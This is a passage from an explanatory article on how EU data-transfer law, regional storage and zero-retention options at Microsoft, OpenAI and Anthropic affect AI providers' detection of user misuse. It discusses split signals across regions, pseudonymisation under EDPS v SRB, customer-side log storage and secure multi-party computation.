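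If the San Francisco investigator forwards the file to Singapore, the parent must follow the rules on onward transfers. Under the Data Privacy Framework, it needs a contract that obliges the recipient to give the data the same level of protection. The framework does not cover Singapore.

If the provider has no valid ground for the Singapore step, it can wait for the Dublin office to open. The tester might then lose a night of her four days. If the provider goes ahead anyway, the illegal transfer doesn't necessarily make the ban unlawful, but she can complain to the CNIL about the transfer separately and claim compensation for any harm she can prove. The compensation may be small. In *Bindl* (2025), a case under the parallel rules for EU institutions, the General Court ordered the European Commission to pay a German man €400 because its website had sent his IP address to Meta in the United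 States without a safeguard.

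## What does keeping data in one region do to misuse detection?

A provider can avoid most disputes over transfers by keeping European conversations in Europe, or by not keeping conversations at all. Regional storage limits which conversations an investigator can compare, and keeping conversations only briefly limits how far back the investigator can look. Providers offer both options mainly to businesses. OpenAI, for example, offers regional storage for ChatGPT to its Enterprise and Edu customers.

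### What the providers keep, and where

Microsoft stores flagged conversations separately in each Azure "geography", the area where a customer sets up its models. If the models are in the European Economic Area, the employees who may read the conversations work there too. They request items by ID from secured computers, with a manager's approval. If a customer lets Microsoft run the model on servers anywhere in the world, the flagged conversations still stay in the chosen geography. According to an answer on the company's support forum (Microsoft Q&A, 2025), Microsoft keeps them for up to 30 days.

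Customers with reduced monitoring, who have switched off human review, have no such store. If the software detects serious abuse, Microsoft may ask them to switch human review back on.

Businesses connect their own software to OpenAI's models through its API. By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts, answers and classifier results for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or a safety concern requires it. Customers who want their data kept in Europe can't use this default and need OpenAI's approval for one of four forms of restricted logging. Customers who choose the American region don't face this requirement. Under the best-known form, zero data retention, OpenAI stores no prompts or answers once it has processed a request, with a few exceptions. Choosing Europe therefore also changes how OpenAI monitors for misuse.

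Regional storage can also cover less than customers expect. In Europe, OpenAI stores content and runs the model within the region, but in Britain, Canada and Japan it promises only to store content locally. Account details and usage statistics may leave any region.

Anthropic offers the least choice of region on its own platform. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, customers can run Claude in the United States or wherever there is capacity, but can store data only in the United States. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists Amazon's and Google's clouds as options for Europe. On Amazon's service, Bedrock, Amazon is the data processor instead of Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Anthropic keeps the text of conversations flagged on its own platform for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven.

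| Service | What software scans | What is kept, and for how long | Who may read it, and from where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, models in the EEA | Prompts, answers and patterns of use | Flagged material, in the customer's geography, up to 30 days | Authorised employees in the EEA |
| Microsoft, reduced monitoring | Prompts and answers as they arrive | No conversations for review | Nobody at Microsoft |
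| OpenAI, standard API | Prompts and answers | Prompts, answers and classifier results, normally up to 30 days | Staff may review flagged content; location not stated |
| OpenAI, Europe with zero retention | Each exchange separately | No conversations, except images flagged as possible child abuse material | Reviewers of those images |
| Anthropic, strongest models on its own API | Single exchanges and patterns over time | Everything for 30 days; flagged conversations up to two years | A small group of approved reviewers, for example after a flag; location not stated |
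| Anthropic's strongest models on Amazon Bedrock | Single exchanges and patterns over time | Everything for 30 days, in Amazon's cloud | Depends on Amazon's terms |

### Retention as a condition for the strongest models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5, and required data from both to be kept for 30 days on every platform. Businesses with zero-retention agreements had to turn retention on to use them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the same rule to their successors, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. The terms for Anthropic's other models are unchanged.

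Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives state espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that software can find only by comparing many requests, which the company has to store for a while.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 under these terms, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models with secret questions, would not run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the questions. Anthropic has since allowed eligible customers to temporarily use the Fable models without retention for internal business applications, while it introduces a system that lets customers store the records themselves.

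OpenAI took the opposite position in August, when its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised that businesses could keep using its most advanced models without data retention. But OpenAI can withdraw this option from a particular customer, with written notice, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep the conversations its classifiers flag and have employees read them.

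### Twelve signals in three places

Suppose a provider's software alerts an investigator when it can link ten suspicious signals to the same group of accounts, and a fraud ring produces twelve in a month. The investigator gets an alert if the provider keeps all its records together, but not if the signals are split five, four and three across three regional stores, because no single store reaches ten.

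The provider could lower the regional threshold to five, but it would then flag many more honest people. Suppose 100,000 honest security professionals each trigger two signals a month on average, independently and at random. About five of them would reach a threshold of ten each month, while about 5,300 would reach a threshold of five.

Customers also divide the records when they buy from several companies. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (Huijts and Suilen, 2025) describes a six-month pilot at Fontys, a Dutch university of applied sciences, in which 300 people used many models through one gateway. To keep most data in Europe, the gateway sent requests for one OpenAI model to Sweden, for Mistral's models to Germany and for some open-source models to France. Claude ran in the United States. Each provider could see only its own share of a student's activity, and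 merging its regional stores would not have shown it the rest. The gateway could match each request to a user or group, but it recorded usage without the content.

### Conversations that no longer exist

Providers often recognise a new kind of misuse only after it has been going on for some time. A provider that keeps conversations for 30 days can then build a classifier for the new pattern and run it over the past month, while one with zero retention can only look for the pattern from then on. Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for two years, but classifiers that weren't built to find the new pattern probably flagged few of the relevant ones. Anthropic also can't recalculate a conversation's score after deleting the text.

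Missing records can harm innocent customers too. The tester mentioned her client's permission somewhere in her account. If the provider had never stored that message, an employee reviewing her appeal would have only the alert and whatever she sent in. OpenAI expects zero-retention customers to investigate alerts in their own systems and share material if they want to appeal. A bank with its own logs can do this much more easily than a sole trader.

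### Nights, languages and rare expertise

If files can't leave a region, the provider needs reviewers in every region. Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. A provider that always wants one specialist each in cyber attacks, biological risks and child safety on duty needs about 13 people, or about 38 across three regions that can't share files. If the workload were small enough, one global team of 13 could do the same job, and few of them would have to work at night if their offices were in three time zones.

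Keeping data in one region makes misuse harder to detect in some languages. The EU has 24 official languages, and people in Europe write to chatbots in many others. If a team in Dublin can't show a Vietnamese conversation to a colleague in Asia, it has to find a Vietnamese speaker in Europe or rely on machine translation, which may make a joke read like a threat.

A very large company can staff a regional review team, as Microsoft does in Europe. A smaller provider might have only one person there who can judge exploit code. If that person is on holiday, the tester's account could stay suspended until after her deadline, even if the specialist clears it within minutes of returning.

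A provider can reduce this problem by sharing detection methods between regions instead of data. When the American team discovers a new scam, it can write a search for that scam, and the team in Dublin can run the search on European conversations and report only the number of matches. This helps with scams that are common everywhere, but it doesn't reveal whether a case in Dublin and a case in Singapore involve the same people.

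### Scanning without storing

Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic already let some customers have their conversations scanned but not stored. Software checks each exchange as it happens, and the provider then discards the text. This can stop an openly dangerous request just as well as monitoring with full records. But OpenAI acknowledges that its existing checks of this kind evaluate each interaction separately.

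A provider could discard the text but keep a running count of signals for each account. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) cites Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, who points out that a system has to retain some information to detect behaviour over time. A count takes up little space and reveals little, but it doesn't let an investigator check whether the signals were right.

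### Sending only scores to a central team

If each regional store sent its count to a central team, the team could add five, four and three, and the total would trigger its alert. The stores would need a shared identifier, such as a code derived from a payment card, to show that the counts belong together. OpenAI's terms may allow something like this, because they let metadata without customer content leave the region and describe classifier results as metadata derived from that content. They don't specify whether OpenAI sends such results outside the region.

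Sending such counts to a company outside Europe is normally a transfer. A provider might hope to avoid this by pseudonymising the data, which means replacing names and account numbers with codes and keeping the key separately. It would rely on *EDPS v SRB*, where the Court of Justice accepted on 4 September 2025 that coded data may not be personal for a recipient who can't realistically identify anyone.

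The case followed the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors for comments. It replaced their names with codes, passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, and kept the key. The EDPS found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data. The General Court annulled that finding in 2023 because the EDPS had not examined whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

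The Court of Justice set aside the General Court's judgment. It held that the duty to name recipients arises when the sender collects the data, so it depends on whether the sender can identify people. The SRB therefore had to name Deloitte as a recipient, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify anyone from the comments.

A provider's Irish company that holds the key still has personal data and must tell customers who receives the coded version. Its American parent could treat the scores as anonymous only if it had no realistic way to get the key. The parent would find that hard to show if it runs the account system or can give the Irish company orders. An outside research group that received only coded counts would have a stronger case. The Court did not decide whether the transfer rules apply to data that are personal for the sender but not for the recipient.

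Someone also has to be able to match the code to an account, or the provider won't know which account to suspend. The provider could leave that step to its team in Dublin. The central team would report that a certain code had reached twelve signals, and only the Dublin team would look up the account and read the conversations. This proposal would work only if the Irish company could really refuse to hand over the key.

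### Storing the records with the customer

Anthropic and OpenAI are both introducing systems in which software compares a business customer's conversations over time, without the provider's employees reading them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a version in which the records can stay in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's own encryption keys. The software looks for signs of serious misuse, such as cyber attacks, work on biological weapons and stolen passwords, and alerts the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic planned to introduce this in phases from autumn 2026.

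OpenAI calls its version Private Safety Processing. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an account of OpenAI's technical guide by the consultancy Convective, reports that a phased launch began on 22 September 2026. When a classifier refers an exchange or a sampling rule selects it, the system writes an encrypted copy to the customer's storage, where it must stay for 30 days. OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert.

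A European bank could presumably put this storage in Europe and have both regional data and a month of history. Its staff would also have to deal with the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes. Storing records with each customer can split them up even more than storing them by region. If an attacker uses passwords stolen from five companies, the evidence may lie in five separate cloud accounts, and five alerts that give only a category and a severity may not show that one attacker was responsible.

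The provider's software still has to decrypt the conversations to analyse them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that keeping data from a company's employees is different from keeping it from the company's systems, and that neither company had published an independent audit of its design. Confidential computing can give customers more assurance, because the processor decrypts data only inside a sealed area and can prove to outsiders which program is running there. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a 2026 conference talk by Tetali, an engineer at OpenAI, argues that such technology can support strong safety checks without routine human access. It lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

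Appeals are the most awkward of these under European law. If an employee approves a ban after seeing only "cyber abuse, high severity", the ban would probably still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. This matters less while providers offer these systems to companies, which the GDPR doesn't protect. If a provider offered one to sole traders, it would have to get the relevant messages from the customer to review a ban properly.

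### Adding up numbers without revealing them

Secure multi-party computation is a more elegant answer to the split-signal problem. This cryptographic method lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. In a simplified version, the three regions receive secret random numbers that add up to zero, such as 31, −12 and −19. Each region adds its number to its count of signals, so they report 36, −8 and −16. The total is still twelve, but no single report reveals that region's count.

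The EDPB accepted split processing of this kind as an effective safeguard, under strict conditions, in its 2021 recommendations on transfers. For misuse detection by AI providers, it appears to be only a proposal so far. The provider would first have to work out which accounts in different regions belong together, also without revealing one region's records to another. Once the total reached ten, somebody would still have to read the conversations, so the provider would still have to decide who may open a file and from where.

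### How much misuse does localisation let through?

Separate regional stores help protect people's privacy. A provider that linked everything a person had typed in every region over several years would probably catch more misuse, but it would also hold a very detailed profile of that person. If the data stays separate, someone who breaks into one store gets only part of it. Local storage can also make it harder for foreign governments to get the data, though the CLOUD Act limits that protection.

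Storing no data protects people better than storing it locally. In The New York Times' copyright suit, an American court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, OpenAI said the order did not affect zero-retention customers because it never had their data.

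There is much less direct evidence that keeping data in one region has let misuse through. Anthropic reports substantial evidence of attempted misuse in recent months, and says that stolen business passwords are hard to detect without monitoring traffic. That is a good reason to keep some records for some time. But Anthropic doesn't describe a campaign that went undetected because its traces were in different regions. The calculation about split signals is correct, but how much it matters depends on how often serious misuse crosses regions. If most fraud rings keep their accounts in one region, local storage does little to weaken a provider's detection.

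To measure the loss, a provider could take 200 confirmed cases of coordinated misuse from records it already lawfully holds in one place, sort the signals by region and rerun its detection on each region separately. The result would probably understate the loss, since the provider can't include campaigns it never detected. But if 190 of the cases still triggered an alert, the provider would have a weak argument for sending European conversations abroad. If only 80 did, it could show a regulator that regional monitoring misses most of the known cases.
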